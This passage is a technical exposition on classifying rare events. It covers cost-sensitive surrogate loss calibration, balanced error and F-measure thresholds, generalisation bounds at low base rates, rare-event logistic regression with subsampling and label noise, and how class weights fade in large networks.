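Babii, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* that weighting each case by its own cost of error gives the right decisions with several common surrogates, including the logistic loss. In the card example, the weight is 20 + x for a fraudulent payment and 20 + 0.02x for an honest one. Their theorem requires η to stay above some positive number at almost every input. In the monitoring example, that number could be at most 0.00005. The theorem also requires bounded costs, so it doesn't cover heavy-tailed losses with no upper limit.

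### Calibration at a threshold other than 1/2

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2010) extends the theory of calibration to unequal costs. It scales the costs so that a miss costs 1 − c and a false alarm costs c, which makes c the probability threshold for raising an alarm. If the event has probability η at a given input, raising no alarm costs (1 − c)η on average, and raising one costs c(1 − η). The difference is η − c, so a wrong decision adds |η − c| to the excess cost.

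Let L₊(s) be the surrogate loss of score s when the label is positive, and L₋(s) the loss when it is negative. Calibration at c has the same definition as before, with c in place of 1/2 as the boundary between the two decisions. For convex losses that are differentiable at zero, Scott proves that this holds exactly when

L₊′(0) < 0, L₋′(0) > 0 and c·L₊′(0) + (1 − c)·L₋′(0) = 0.

The last condition requires the slope of the conditional risk at score zero to be zero when η = c. As in the proof for equal costs, the sign of this slope determines the sign of the best score. The slope, η·L₊′(0) + (1 − η)·L₋′(0), is linear in η. It must be positive when η is below c and negative when η is above c, so it must be zero at c.

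For an ordinary margin loss, the two slopes are φ′(0) and −φ′(0), so the line crosses zero at η = 1/2. A convex margin loss calibrated for equal costs is therefore not calibrated for any other threshold if the sign of the score determines the decision.

Weighting the loss by the costs moves the crossing point. If we multiply the loss on positive cases by 1 − c and the loss on negative cases by c, the slope is zero when η(1 − c) = (1 − η)c, which simplifies to η = c. Scott shows that this works for any calibrated loss, convex or not.

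Some algorithms for unbalanced data also rescale the scores of one class, using the loss φ(s) for positive cases and βφ(−γs) for negative ones, where β and γ are positive constants. For a convex φ with a negative slope at zero, Scott finds that the cost weights still give the right threshold exactly when β = 1/γ. This rule fails for non-convex losses. For a sigmoid loss with γ = 2 and β = 1/2, the threshold before any cost weighting is about 0.376 instead of 0.5.

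More complicated targets need their own test. In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) study a target that combines the cost of errors with a penalty for treating two demographic groups differently. The penalty moves the threshold by a different amount at each input. The researchers derive a slope condition like Scott's, but theirs depends on both the individual surrogates for the two parts and how those surrogates interact.

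### Weighting the loss or moving the cut-off

Weighting has the same effect as changing the population. A learner that sees cost-weighted cases behaves as if the probability of a failure were

(1 − c)η / [(1 − c)η + c(1 − η)],

which is above 1/2 exactly when η is above c. In the example, this turns 5% into 98% and 0.005% into 4.8%, so both the hinge loss and the logistic loss now flag the risky inputs and no others.

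Removing negative cases at random has the same effect. Elkan proved that a learner that uses the threshold 1/2 will decide at threshold c if we multiply the number of negative cases by c/(1 − c), which is 1/1,000 here. On average, the risky group then has 50 failures and about one negative case, while the other group has 50 failures and about 999 negative cases. Choosing the more common label in each group gives the right decisions. However, 99.9% of the negative cases go unused, so weighting is preferable if the algorithm allows it.

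With the logistic loss, we can instead train on the original data and move the cut-off. Cost weighting raises the ideal score by ln((1 − c)/c), or 6.9 in the example, at every input. Lowering the cut-off on the unweighted score from 0 to −6.9 therefore gives the same decisions. This does not work with the hinge loss, because its ideal score is −1 for both groups.

Elkan recommends training on the data as given and then applying the cost threshold to the estimated probabilities. He argues that changing the class balance has little effect on standard Bayesian methods or on how decision trees grow. With this approach, a change in the costs changes only the threshold and requires no retraining.

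However, the method depends on accurate probabilities near c, and a model can be well calibrated on average but badly wrong around 0.001. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class, give probabilities that are too extreme but usually rank cases correctly. He suggests choosing the cut-off for these classifiers empirically.

Probabilities from a model trained on a rebalanced sample need correcting before we compare them with a cost threshold. Suppose we train on equal numbers of failures and non-failures, and the model gives a 98% chance of failure, or odds of 49 to 1. If the base rate of failure in use is 0.0001, we divide the odds by 9,999, which gives a probability of about 0.5%. Elkan's version of this correction assumes that the base rate has changed but the distribution of inputs within each class has not.

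When the hypothesis class is limited, weighting and moving the cut-off can produce different classifiers even with unlimited data. Moving the cut-off of a linear classifier shifts its boundary but doesn't rotate it. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) gives a simulated example with two features in which the best linear rule for its target has a different orientation from the boundary of a standard support vector machine, so shifting that boundary cannot produce the best rule. Weighting can rotate the boundary because it changes which cases matter most in training, although it may have much less effect in a large network that fits every training case.

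The weights also have to come from the costs. Scott, following Steinwart, warns that weights chosen to cope with unbalanced data are generally not calibrated for the actual costs. One common heuristic gives the two classes equal total weight, which in the example implies a threshold of 0.0001. If there were also 10,000 inputs with a risk of 0.05%, this threshold would flag all of them. It would cause 9,995 false alarms to catch five failures, when catching five failures justifies only 5,000 false alarms.

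### What the general bounds say at low base rates

A rule that never raises an alarm has an error rate of p, so its excess error rate is at most p. A bound on the excess error rate is therefore informative only if it is below p, since we can guarantee p without training a model at all. For the logistic loss with natural logarithms, Mao and colleagues use the bound

excess error rate ≤ √(2 × excess surrogate risk).

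This is below p only when the excess surrogate risk is below p²/2, which is 5 × 10⁻⁹ at p = 0.0001. The lowest possible logistic risk in the example is about 0.00074, so training would have to bring the risk within 0.0007% of that minimum.

A model that forecasts the base rate for every input has an excess logistic risk of about 0.00028. The bound then allows an excess error rate of 2.4%, more than 200 times the base rate. The model's actual excess error rate is zero, because neither it nor the Bayes classifier ever raises an alarm. A tighter bound on errors would still not help, because it would show this model to be optimal even though it misses every rare event.

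Bounds on the excess cost limit the quantity that matters, but they can be just as loose. For logistic losses with general costs, Mao and colleagues give the bound 2√(L_max × excess surrogate risk), where L_max is the largest cost of a single decision. On Scott's scale, L_max is 0.999 in the example and the never-alarm rule has an excess cost of 0.000049. The bound guarantees a lower excess cost than that only if the excess surrogate risk is below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

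Scott's approach gives a much better bound because it uses the value of c. The average weight at an input is w = (1 − c)η + c(1 − η). A wrong decision there adds at least w·ψ(|η − c|/w) to the excess surrogate risk, where ψ is the transform for equal costs. For the logistic loss, this is about (η − c)²/(2w) when the gap between η and c is small. Near the threshold, w is only about 0.002, because failures are rare and the common negative cases have little weight. The general bound in effect allows for weights close to 1.

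With Scott's formula, an excess weighted logistic risk below 6 × 10⁻⁷ guarantees that a decision rule is less costly than never raising an alarm. This threshold is about a thousand times less strict and is 0.3% of the lowest possible weighted risk. For the weighted hinge loss, the excess cost is at most the excess surrogate risk, so an excess risk below 0.000049 is enough, which is almost half the lowest possible weighted risk. These figures are for risks over the whole population. Estimating a weighted risk this precisely from a sample requires enough failures in the sample.

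### How proper losses weight the thresholds

A user who doesn't know the costs in advance needs a loss that works for many thresholds. Reid and Williamson show that a proper loss is calibrated at every threshold exactly when it is strictly proper. They also show how much importance each proper loss gives to each threshold. If perfect forecasts have zero loss, a proper loss can be written as

ℓ(y, q) = ∫₀¹ ℓ_c(y, q)·w(c) dc.

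Here q is the forecast, and ℓ_c is the cost-sensitive loss for a decision-maker with threshold c, who loses 1 − c for a miss and c for a false alarm. The function w(c) is the weight on threshold c and is different from w, the average weight at an input. For the log loss, w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)). For the squared loss (q² for a negative case and (1 − q)² for a positive one), w(c) = 2 for every c.

For example, suppose a failure occurs after a forecast of q. Every decision-maker with a threshold c above q misses it and incurs a loss of 1 − c. Weighting these losses by 1/(c(1 − c)) and integrating over c from q to 1 gives −ln q, the log loss.

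If the true probability is η and the forecast is off by δ, only thresholds between the true probability and the forecast lead to a wrong decision. Each such threshold c adds |η − c|·w(c) to the excess loss. If w hardly changes over this range, the total is about w(c)·δ²/2. The excess is therefore δ² for squared loss and about δ²/(2c(1 − c)) for log loss. The excess log loss is about 500 times the excess squared loss at c = 0.001, but only twice as large at c = 1/2.

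In the monitoring example, forecasting the base rate for every input gives a squared loss only 2.6% above its minimum but a log loss 37% above its minimum. Both losses are strictly proper, so a perfect minimiser of either would identify the risky inputs. But if training stops slightly early or the model has limited flexibility, the model is more likely to miss those inputs with the squared loss than with the log loss.

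The log loss gives even more weight to thresholds that may not matter. Its weight at c = 0.00001 is 100 times its weight at 0.001, so fitting a limited model to separate one-in-a-million risks from one-in-100,000 risks may make it less accurate where decisions change. Weighting the log loss for a threshold of 0.001 does not remove this emphasis. A short calculation shows that this roughly halves the weight on thresholds near 0.001 and divides the weight at 1/2 by 500, but leaves the weight on the lowest thresholds almost unchanged. Reid and Williamson suggest tailoring w to the problem, although this requires at least a range of plausible costs.

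### Balanced error

Many users don't state how bad each kind of error is and choose a measure that seems suitable for rare classes. Singh and Khim (2021) note in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* that earlier work had found that such measures differ essentially in how they set the threshold. Each threshold c implies that a miss is (1 − c)/c times as bad as a false alarm.

The balanced error is the average of the miss rate among failures and the false alarm rate among non-failures. *Under-bagging Nearest Neighbors for Imbalanced Classification* (2021) and others study the equivalent AM measure, which is 1 minus the balanced error, so a shortfall in AM is an equal excess in balanced error. Never raising an alarm and flagging everything both have a balanced error of 50%. Flagging the risky inputs reduces it to 25%.

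Raising an alarm at an input lowers the miss rate in proportion to η/p and raises the false alarm rate in proportion to (1 − η)/(1 − p). The first effect is larger exactly when η is above p, so the threshold on η is the base rate p. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (2023) calls the resulting rule the balanced Bayes classifier. According to Mao and colleagues, Menon and co-authors in 2013 characterised the optimal rule for the AM measure as a threshold on η.

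Scott's theorem implies that weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency makes any calibrated loss calibrated for the balanced error. Applying a threshold of p to accurate probability estimates also works. Both methods require estimating p from the data. The balanced error is easy to target, but it counts one miss as equal to (1 − p)/p false alarms. That ratio is 9,999 in the example, and it would roughly double if failures became half as common, even if each failure did the same harm.

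### The F-measure

The F₁ measure ignores correct silence altogether. It equals

F₁ = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the failures caught, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. Never raising an alarm scores zero. Flagging the risky inputs scores 100/(100 + 950 + 50), about 0.091, and flagging everything scores 0.0002.

F₁ is a ratio, so it is not an average of losses over individual cases. Mao and colleagues deal with this by turning the ratio into a cost-sensitive problem. The denominator of F₁ is the number of alarms plus the number of failures, so F₁ is at least λ exactly when

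2TP − λ(alarms + failures) ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, flagging an input adds 2η − λ to the left-hand side on average, so the best rule flags inputs with η above λ/2. The largest possible left-hand side is zero when λ equals the best achievable score F*, so the optimal threshold is F*/2. In the example this is 4.5%, just below the 5% risk of the flagged inputs.

F* is unknown at first, but we can search for it by guessing values λ. At λ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25, no input is above it, and the left-hand side is −50, so a score of 0.5 is impossible. At λ = 0.05, flagging the risky inputs gives 100 − 0.05 × 1,100 = 45, so a higher score is possible. Repeatedly halving the interval between these guesses leads to 0.091. The METRO algorithms of Mao and colleagues train a cost-sensitive surrogate for each λ, and either halve the interval in this way or try a grid of values and keep the best.

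An older method first estimates η, then picks the cut-off that scores best on the data. Mao and colleagues credit Koyejo and co-authors with proving in 2014 that this method is consistent for a broad family of measures, including F₁, the AM measure and other ratios of the four counts. Their example of the wrongly oriented linear boundary, which uses F₀.₅, also in this family, shows that the method can still miss the best rule in a limited class.

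METRO's own guarantee covers limited classes of rules and finite samples, but it is weak when failures are rare. It divides the error in the cost-sensitive problem by the measure's smallest possible denominator. For F₁, this denominator as a share of the population is p if the class contains a rule that never raises an alarm. At p = 0.0001, this multiplies the error by 10,000.

Another problem with F₁ as a target is that the optimal threshold depends on how well the best classifier can do. At a threshold of 0.045, a miss counts as much as 21 false alarms. If new measurements made it possible to predict every failure, F* would be 1, the threshold would be 1/2, and a miss would count as much as one false alarm, even if a missed failure did the same harm as before.

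### A limit on false alarms

In a Neyman–Pearson problem, the user limits the false alarm rate and minimizes misses within that limit. This suits a team that can investigate only a certain number of alarms. The best rule again flags the inputs with the highest η, because they yield the most failures per false alarm, and stops when the false alarm rate reaches the limit.

A strictly proper loss is therefore a consistent starting point. We estimate η, then set the cut-off on separate data so that the false alarm rate matches the limit. Setting this cut-off requires only negative cases, which are plentiful when failures are rare. A limit on the miss rate would be much harder to check because we would have to estimate that rate from the few failures in the sample.

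A simple cut-off may not use all the false alarms that a limit allows. Suppose the team in the example accepts at most 475 false alarms. Flagging all the risky inputs causes 950, and a cut-off above 5% flags nothing. Flagging half of the risky inputs at random causes 475 false alarms and catches 25 failures on average. Singh and Khim prove more generally that randomised classifiers sometimes do better than the best deterministic one. If the inputs differ in some recorded detail, an arbitrary rule based on that detail can replace the random choice.

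The table compares the targets in the monitoring example.

| Target | Optimal threshold | Value in the example | False alarms that one miss is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost, with a miss worth 1,000 false alarms | a/(a + m) | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Balanced error | p | 0.0001 | 9,999 |
| F₁ | F*/2 | 0.045 | 21 |
| At most 475 false alarms | set by the limit | 0.05, with a random choice at the threshold | 19 |

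A high limit on false alarms can lead to wasteful alarms. If the team accepted 10,000 false alarms, the rule with the fewest misses would flag all the risky inputs and use the remaining 9,050 false alarms on the others, catching 0.45 more failures on average. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the team would do better to leave those 9,050 unused.

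## How much data do the guarantees need, and how many rare events?

The conversions and thresholds above apply to risks over the whole population, but training minimises an average over a sample. General bounds limit the difference to a term that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. At a base rate of 0.0001, this term is still far too large for a useful guarantee with a million cases. Sharper results replace n with the number of failures in the sample, about 100 in this example.

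### From the sample to the decisions

Bartlett and colleagues describe the simplest way to bound the estimation error. Suppose that for every function in H, the average surrogate loss on the sample is within ε of the surrogate risk. Let f̂ be the function in H with the lowest sample average and f* the one with the lowest surrogate risk. The surrogate risk of f̂ is at most ε above its sample average. That average is no higher than the sample average of f*, which is at most ε above the surrogate risk of f*. The estimation error is therefore at most 2ε.

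The size of ε depends on how well H can fit pure noise, and *Rademacher complexity* measures this. Toss a coin for each case to get σᵢ = +1 or −1, and find the function in H whose scores agree best with the coins. The complexity is the average agreement:

Rad(H) = E[sup over f in H of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)].

Consider linear functions w·x whose weights have length at most Λ, with inputs of length at most r. The w that attains the supremum points in the direction of Σ σᵢxᵢ, so the supremum is Λ/n times the length of this sum. The coins σᵢ are independent, so the cross terms cancel on average and the mean squared length is at most nr². The mean length is therefore at most r√n, which gives Rad(H) ≤ Λr/√n.

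A standard theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, we can take ε = 2L·Rad(H) + b√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Here L is the steepest slope of the surrogate and b is the difference between its largest and smallest possible values. Putting 2ε into the H-consistency bound gives

R(f̂) − R(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(4L·Rad(H) + 2b√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) + M_φ(H)).

- **4L·Rad(H)** allows for functions that look good on the sample because they fit its noise.
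- **2b√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))** allows for an unrepresentative sample. A smaller δ makes the bound more reliable but looser.
- **M_φ(H)**, the minimisability gap of the surrogate, does not shrink as the sample grows.
- **Γ** converts surrogate risk into error rate. Without limits on the scores, it is Γ(t) = t for the hinge loss, and Γ(t) = √(2t) is valid for the logistic loss with natural logarithms.

If training stops short of the lowest average loss on the sample, the shortfall goes inside the brackets too.

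To compare f̂ with the Bayes classifier, we add the approximation error R(H) − R* to the bound. Zhong points out that this error stays outside Γ, whereas the excess-risk bound puts the surrogate's approximation error inside it. With the logistic loss, an error of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the bound if it is outside Γ, but can add up to 0.14 if it is inside. This advantage depends on the minimisability gap being small, because that gap is also inside Γ.

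### A million cases and a base rate of 0.0001

Suppose there are a million cases, the inputs have length at most 1, and the weights, including the intercept, have length at most 10. The scores then lie between −10 and 10, which is barely wide enough for the monitoring example, where the ideal logistic score for the low-risk inputs is −9.9. The table uses δ = 0.05 and makes the favourable assumptions that the minimisability gaps are zero and that the limits on the scores do not weaken the conversion.

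| | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|
| Term for fitting noise | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Term for an unrepresentative sample | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Bound on surrogate estimation error | 0.067 | 0.070 |
| Bound on excess error rate | 0.37 | 0.070 |
| Cases needed for a bound of 0.0001 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 4.9 × 10¹¹ |

Never raising an alarm already guarantees an excess error rate of at most 0.0001. The logistic bound is about 3,700 times that figure, and the hinge bound is about 700 times it.

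### When the error falls faster than 1/√n

The argument above is pessimistic because it requires the sample to be accurate for every function in H, including those clearly worse than f*. Suppose that f has a surrogate risk ε above that of f*, and that the difference between their losses on a random case has variance at most vε for some constant v. On a sample of n cases, the average difference then fluctuates by about √(vε/n). f is likely to have a lower average loss than f* on the sample only if this fluctuation is at least as large as ε, which requires ε ≤ v/n. The estimation error is then of order 1/n.

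Bartlett and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks in this way if the loss is sufficiently curved, the scores are bounded and H is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. Linear functions with a limit on the length of the weight vector form a convex class, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not. Under these conditions, the rate for linear functions with a fixed number of features is 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. A rate of (ln n)/n is also possible for a small class if some function in it has zero surrogate risk.

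Minimising the number of errors directly can reach the same rate. This requires the Bayes classifier to be in H, η to be at least a fixed distance from 1/2 wherever it doesn't equal 1/2, and H to have a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way). But this minimisation is usually intractable.

Rare events make the constants in the fast rate worse because they require very negative scores, where the logistic loss is almost flat. At a score of −10 its second derivative is only 0.000045, and the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues involves the inverse of the smallest curvature. For scores between −10 and 10 and δ = 0.05, one term of their bound is K × 264,000/n, where K is an unspecified constant. If K were 1, this term would be 0.26 at a million cases and would drop below the ordinary bound only beyond about 15 million. Since this is an upper bound,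 it does not prove that learning with the logistic loss is this slow.

Even a surrogate estimation error of exactly 1/n would not guarantee a useful bound. At a million cases, the square-root conversion would turn an error of 0.000001 into a bound of 0.0014 on the excess error rate, which is 14 times the base rate. In the monitoring example, however, η is either 0.05 or 0.00005, never near 1/2, so the excess error rate is at most about 1.8 times the excess surrogate risk, or 0.0000018. This bound is informative, but only about the error rate, which in this example is lowest when no alarm is ever raised.

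### Counting failures instead of cases

Guarantees for rare events can be tighter if they account for the fact that small frequencies fluctuate less. Suppose the base rate of failures is p = 0.0001 and a rule misses half of them, so missed failures make up a share q = 0.00005 of the population. In a sample of n = 1,000,000, the observed share typically fluctuates by about √(q/n), or 0.000007. Dividing by p gives an uncertainty of about 7 percentage points in the miss rate. A general allowance of 1/√n would be 0.001, or 10 after division by p, which is uninformative because a miss rate cannot exceed 1.

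*Relative-deviation bounds* extend this reasoning to all the rules in a class at once. A classical inequality of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

q ≤ q̂ + 2√(qK/n), with K = ln S(2n) + ln(4/δ).

Here q̂ is the share of missed failures in the sample and S(2n) is the largest number of ways the class can split 2n points. After division by p, the term under the square root is the miss rate times K/(np), so the expected number of failures, np, replaces n.

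If a rule catches every failure in the sample, the inequality implies that its true miss rate is at most 4K/(np). For linear classifiers with ten features and a million cases, Cover's counting theorem gives K ≈ 135. With 100 failures, the bound is 5.4, which is useless because a miss rate can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% requires about 7,100 failures, or 71 million cases at this base rate. The same guarantee for a rule chosen before seeing the data requires only 29 failures, so most of the requirement comes from using the data to choose a rule from the class.

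Classical relative-deviation bounds apply to yes-or-no outcomes. *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* extends them to bounded surrogate losses and to the balanced risk, which gives the average loss on each class equal weight. It proves that minimising the balanced risk on the sample gives an excess risk of order 1/√(np), up to a logarithmic factor, for function classes of limited complexity. Earlier work on imbalanced data had obtained a bound of order 1/(p√n), which exceeds 1 whenever p is below 1/√n. With a variance condition like the one in the previous subsection, the rate improves to 1/(np). The table omits constants and logarithms.

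| Cases at p = 0.0001 | Expected failures | 1/(p√n) | 1/√(np) | 1/(np) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The slower of the two new rates comes from applying an ordinary uniform bound to the failures alone, with their number in place of n. This works because, given the labels, the failures in the sample are independent draws from the population of failures. The theorem in *Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* also includes the variance of the loss within each class, which leads to a result about nearest-neighbour classifiers. These classifiers, which decide each case from the k most similar cases in the sample, remain consistent as failures become rarer if kp grows without limit. At p = 0.0001, k must therefore be well above 10,000, so that a typical neighbourhood contains several failures.

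The number of failures also limits how precisely a sample can measure the cost-weighted risk. If the loss on each failure is about 1, the measured risk has an uncertainty of about √(p/n), which is 0.00001 for a million cases. The excess weighted hinge risk that was low enough to beat never raising an alarm, 0.000049, is about five times this uncertainty. The corresponding excess for the weighted logistic risk was 0.0000006, and measuring a single model's risk that precisely would take about 28,000 failures. Comparing two similar models on the same sample is easier, because much of the random error cancels.

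### What logistic regression learns from a few events

In 2007, Art Owen studied logistic regression when the number of events stays fixed and the number of non-events grows without limit. The intercept tends to minus infinity, but the slope tends to a finite value.

Suppose there is a single feature x, with intercept α and slope β. The fitted probabilities must add up to the number of events, and the sum of x weighted by these probabilities must equal the sum of x over the events. When events are rare, each probability is close to e^(α + βx). Dividing the second condition by the first removes the intercept:

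E₀[x·e^(βx)] / E₀[e^(βx)] = mean of x among the events,

where E₀ is the average over the non-events. If x has a standard normal distribution among the non-events, the left-hand side is exactly β. The slope therefore tends to the mean of the events, and nothing else about the events matters.

This can make a linear model miss a simple pattern. Suppose the non-events are standard normal and there are 100 events, half at −5 and half at +5. The mean of the events is 0, so the slope tends to 0 as the number of non-events grows, and every input gets about the same probability. But an alarm whenever x is outside the range from −4.5 to 4.5 would catch every event, with about seven false alarms per million non-events. More non-events would not help the linear model. The analyst could fix it by adding x² as a feature, but would have to know that extreme values in both directions indicate events.

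Owen's result also suggests how precise the slope can be. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 among the events, its mean over n₁ events has a standard error of 1/√n₁, however many non-events there are. Wang (2020) proves a general version in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, assuming that the logistic model is correct, that the base rate falls towards zero while the number of events still grows, and that the features do not have heavy tails. The errors in the coefficients are then of order 1/√n₁ instead of 1/√n. With one feature, the variance of the estimated slope is approximately 1/(n₁s²), where s² is the variance of the feature among the events.

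In Wang's simulation, the covariate is standard normal for non-events and normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for events, so the true slope is 1. Each row of the table summarises 1,000 repetitions.

| Cases | Average number of events | Typical error in the slope | Mean squared error × events | Mean squared error × cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.17 | 1.09 | 272 |
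| 100,000 | 80 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1,249 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 6,732 |

According to the theorem, the fourth column should approach 1, and the simulated values are close to 1. When the number of cases grows a thousandfold, the number of events grows only eightfold, so the typical error falls by a factor of only three.

### Bias when there are very few events

With few events, the coefficients are also biased. A model with no features estimates the log-odds of an event from its observed frequency. The frequency is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. For rare events, the bias is about −1/(2n₁), where n₁ is the number of events. This is −0.005 for 100 events and −0.05 for 10, while the standard errors are about 0.1 and 0.32.

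In 2001, the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng studied this bias in models with features. They calculated the approximate bias from the fitted model, subtracted it from the coefficients, and also adjusted the predicted probabilities for uncertainty in the coefficients. Correcting a coefficient does not necessarily improve a probability. For example, in the model without features and with 10 events, removing the bias from the log-odds makes the estimated frequency about 5% too high on average.

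The bias matters more when several computers fit separate models and average the results. If 20 computers share 100 events, each has about five, and each estimate of the log-odds has a bias of about −0.1. Averaging reduces the random error but not the bias. Li, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, show that dividing the data at random can be inefficient for this reason. They recommend giving every computer all the events and dividing up only the non-events, with weights to correct for the changed proportions. The averaged estimate then has the same limiting distribution as one from the full data.

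### Discarding non-events and duplicating events

If precision depends on the number of events, most of the non-events may be unnecessary. Wang considers keeping every event and a random share π₀ of the non-events. This changes the base rate, which we can correct for by weighting each remaining non-event by 1/π₀, or by fitting the model without weights and adding ln π₀ to the intercept. Wang proves that neither method loses any precision in the limit if the remaining non-events still far outnumber the events.

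The table applies Wang's formulas to one standard normal feature with a slope of 1. It gives the variance of the estimated slope relative to its variance when all the data are used.

| Non-events kept per event | With weights | Without weights, intercept corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 3.0 |

With a million cases and 100 events, keeping 100 non-events per event discards about 99% of the data but increases the variance by only 5%. The common practice of keeping equal numbers of events and non-events loses much more precision. In Wang's simulation with 100,000 cases and about 400 events, equal numbers clearly reduced precision, while keeping more than a tenth of the non-events gave almost the same precision as using all of them.

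The right subsample size depends on the data. Agassi, Keret and Gorfine (2024), in *Mastering Rare Event Analysis*, split the variance into a part that remains with the full data and a part that shrinks as the subsample grows. They estimate both parts from small preliminary samples, so before fitting the main model, a user can see how much precision would be lost at each subsample size. Unlike Wang, they assume that the base rate settles at a small positive value as the full sample grows.

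Duplicating events adds no information and can reduce precision. Wang studies a scheme that adds a random number of copies of each event, λ on average, and then weights the data to compensate. The variance is multiplied by

1 + λ/(1 + λ)².

The factor is largest at λ = 1, where the variance is 25% higher. Some events then count once and others three or four times, which adds noise. Giving every event the same number of copies, with matching weights, would reproduce the original fit exactly. Without the weights, duplicating events until the classes are equal and then correcting the intercept raises the variance by about 52% in the example from the table. This increase is smaller than the one from discarding non-events until the classes are equal, but duplication makes the data set larger.

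These results concern how precisely the coefficients are estimated when the logistic model is correct. They do not cover how rebalancing can change the fit of a model too limited to represent the true probabilities.

### Many features, few of them relevant

Rare events are harder to study when there are many candidate features, such as thousands of genes that might cause a rare disease. In *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that only some of the features affect the outcome. They use the adaptive lasso, which penalises the size of each coefficient, more heavily if a preliminary estimate of it was small. Under their conditions, the method identifies the relevant features with probability approaching 1. The precision of the remaining coefficients then depends on the number of events and on the relevant features,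 but not on the irrelevant ones.

One condition of the theorem requires every relevant coefficient to be much larger than √(ln s/n₁), where s is the number of relevant features and n₁ is the number of events. With ten relevant features and 100 events, this threshold is about 0.15, so the theorem doesn't guarantee finding effects near or below that size. Adding non-events doesn't lower the threshold.

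Wang and colleagues also address a flaw in earlier methods that favour informative non-events when choosing which to keep: their measure of information depends on the units of the features. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres can let it dominate the selection, even if it has no effect on the outcome. In a simulation, rescaling one feature by factors from 0.01 to 100 substantially changed the prediction errors of two such methods, and at some scales they did little better than random selection. Wang and colleagues' method chooses the sampling probabilities to minimise prediction error, which does not depend on the units.

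### Wrong labels

All these results assume that the recorded events are real, but at low base rates even a small rate of labelling errors can make many of them false. Suppose that a million cases include 100 failures and that 0.1% of the non-failures are mislabelled. About 1,000 non-failures are then recorded as failures, so about nine in ten recorded failures are false. With an error rate of only 0.01%, equal to the base rate, about half would be false.

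The labelling errors change the probabilities that the model learns. In the monitoring example, the probability of a positive label rises from 0.00005 to 0.00105 for the low-risk inputs and from 0.05 to about 0.051 for the risky ones. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the cost-sensitive threshold is just under 0.001. A perfectly trained model would therefore flag all million inputs, which is about ten times as bad as never raising an alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.002 would restore the right decisions if the analyst knew that the error rate was 0.1% for every kind of input, but in practice the rate may differ between inputs.

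Wrong labels also distort the slope. In the setting of Wang's simulation, the real failures have a mean of 1 and the mislabelled non-failures have a mean of 0. With 100 real failures and 1,000 mislabelled non-failures, the mean of the labelled failures is 0.09. By Owen's result, the estimated slope falls from about 1 to about 0.09. Its standard error is only about 0.03, because the data appear to contain 1,100 failures, so the estimate looks precise even though it is wrong.

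Labelling real failures as non-failures does much less damage to training. If 10% of the 100 real failures are mislabelled this way, 90 correctly labelled ones remain, and the other ten join almost a million non-failures. Checking the 1,100 labelled failures by hand is therefore worthwhile if experts can recognise a real failure. The same check matters for test data, because with these labels a perfect detector would seem to miss 1,000 of the 1,100 labelled failures.

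## Does giving rare classes more weight work in large neural networks?

Weighting the loss by the costs gives the right threshold over the whole population, but a large neural network can fit every case in its training sample. Its average loss on the sample then approaches zero whatever positive weights we choose, because weights only determine how a model trades off cases that it cannot all fit. The weights can still affect decisions on new cases by changing the path that training takes, but this effect fades as training continues. Calibration does not prevent the weights from losing their effect, because it concerns the risk over the population and not the loss on the sample.

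### Why the effect fades

For a large margin m, the logistic and exponential losses are both close to e^(−m). Multiplying by a weight w gives

w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln w. A weight of 1,000 lowers it by 6.9, which matters when margins are around 10 but hardly at all when they are around 1,000. If the model can separate the classes, scaling up all its scores always reduces the loss, so the margins grow without limit.

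Suppose there are only two training cases, a failure at x = 1 with a weight of 1,000 and a non-failure at x = −1 with a weight of 1. The model's score is ax + b, with a and b starting at zero, and it raises an alarm to the right of the boundary, the point where the score is zero. With the exponential loss and very small gradient steps, the failure's margin after training time t (the number of steps times their size) is ln(1 + 2,000t), and the non-failure's is ln(1 + 2t).

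| Training time t | Margin of the failure | Margin of the non-failure | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 1.1 | −0.75 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 5.3 | −0.39 |
| 10,000 | 16.8 | 9.9 | −0.26 |
| 1 million | 21.4 | 14.5 | −0.19 |
| 10¹² | 35.2 | 28.3 | −0.11 |

The margins soon differ by about 6.9, and this gap stays the same while both margins keep growing, so the boundary drifts back to zero, where it would be without the weight. The model classifies both cases correctly throughout, so this drift cannot be detected from the training error.

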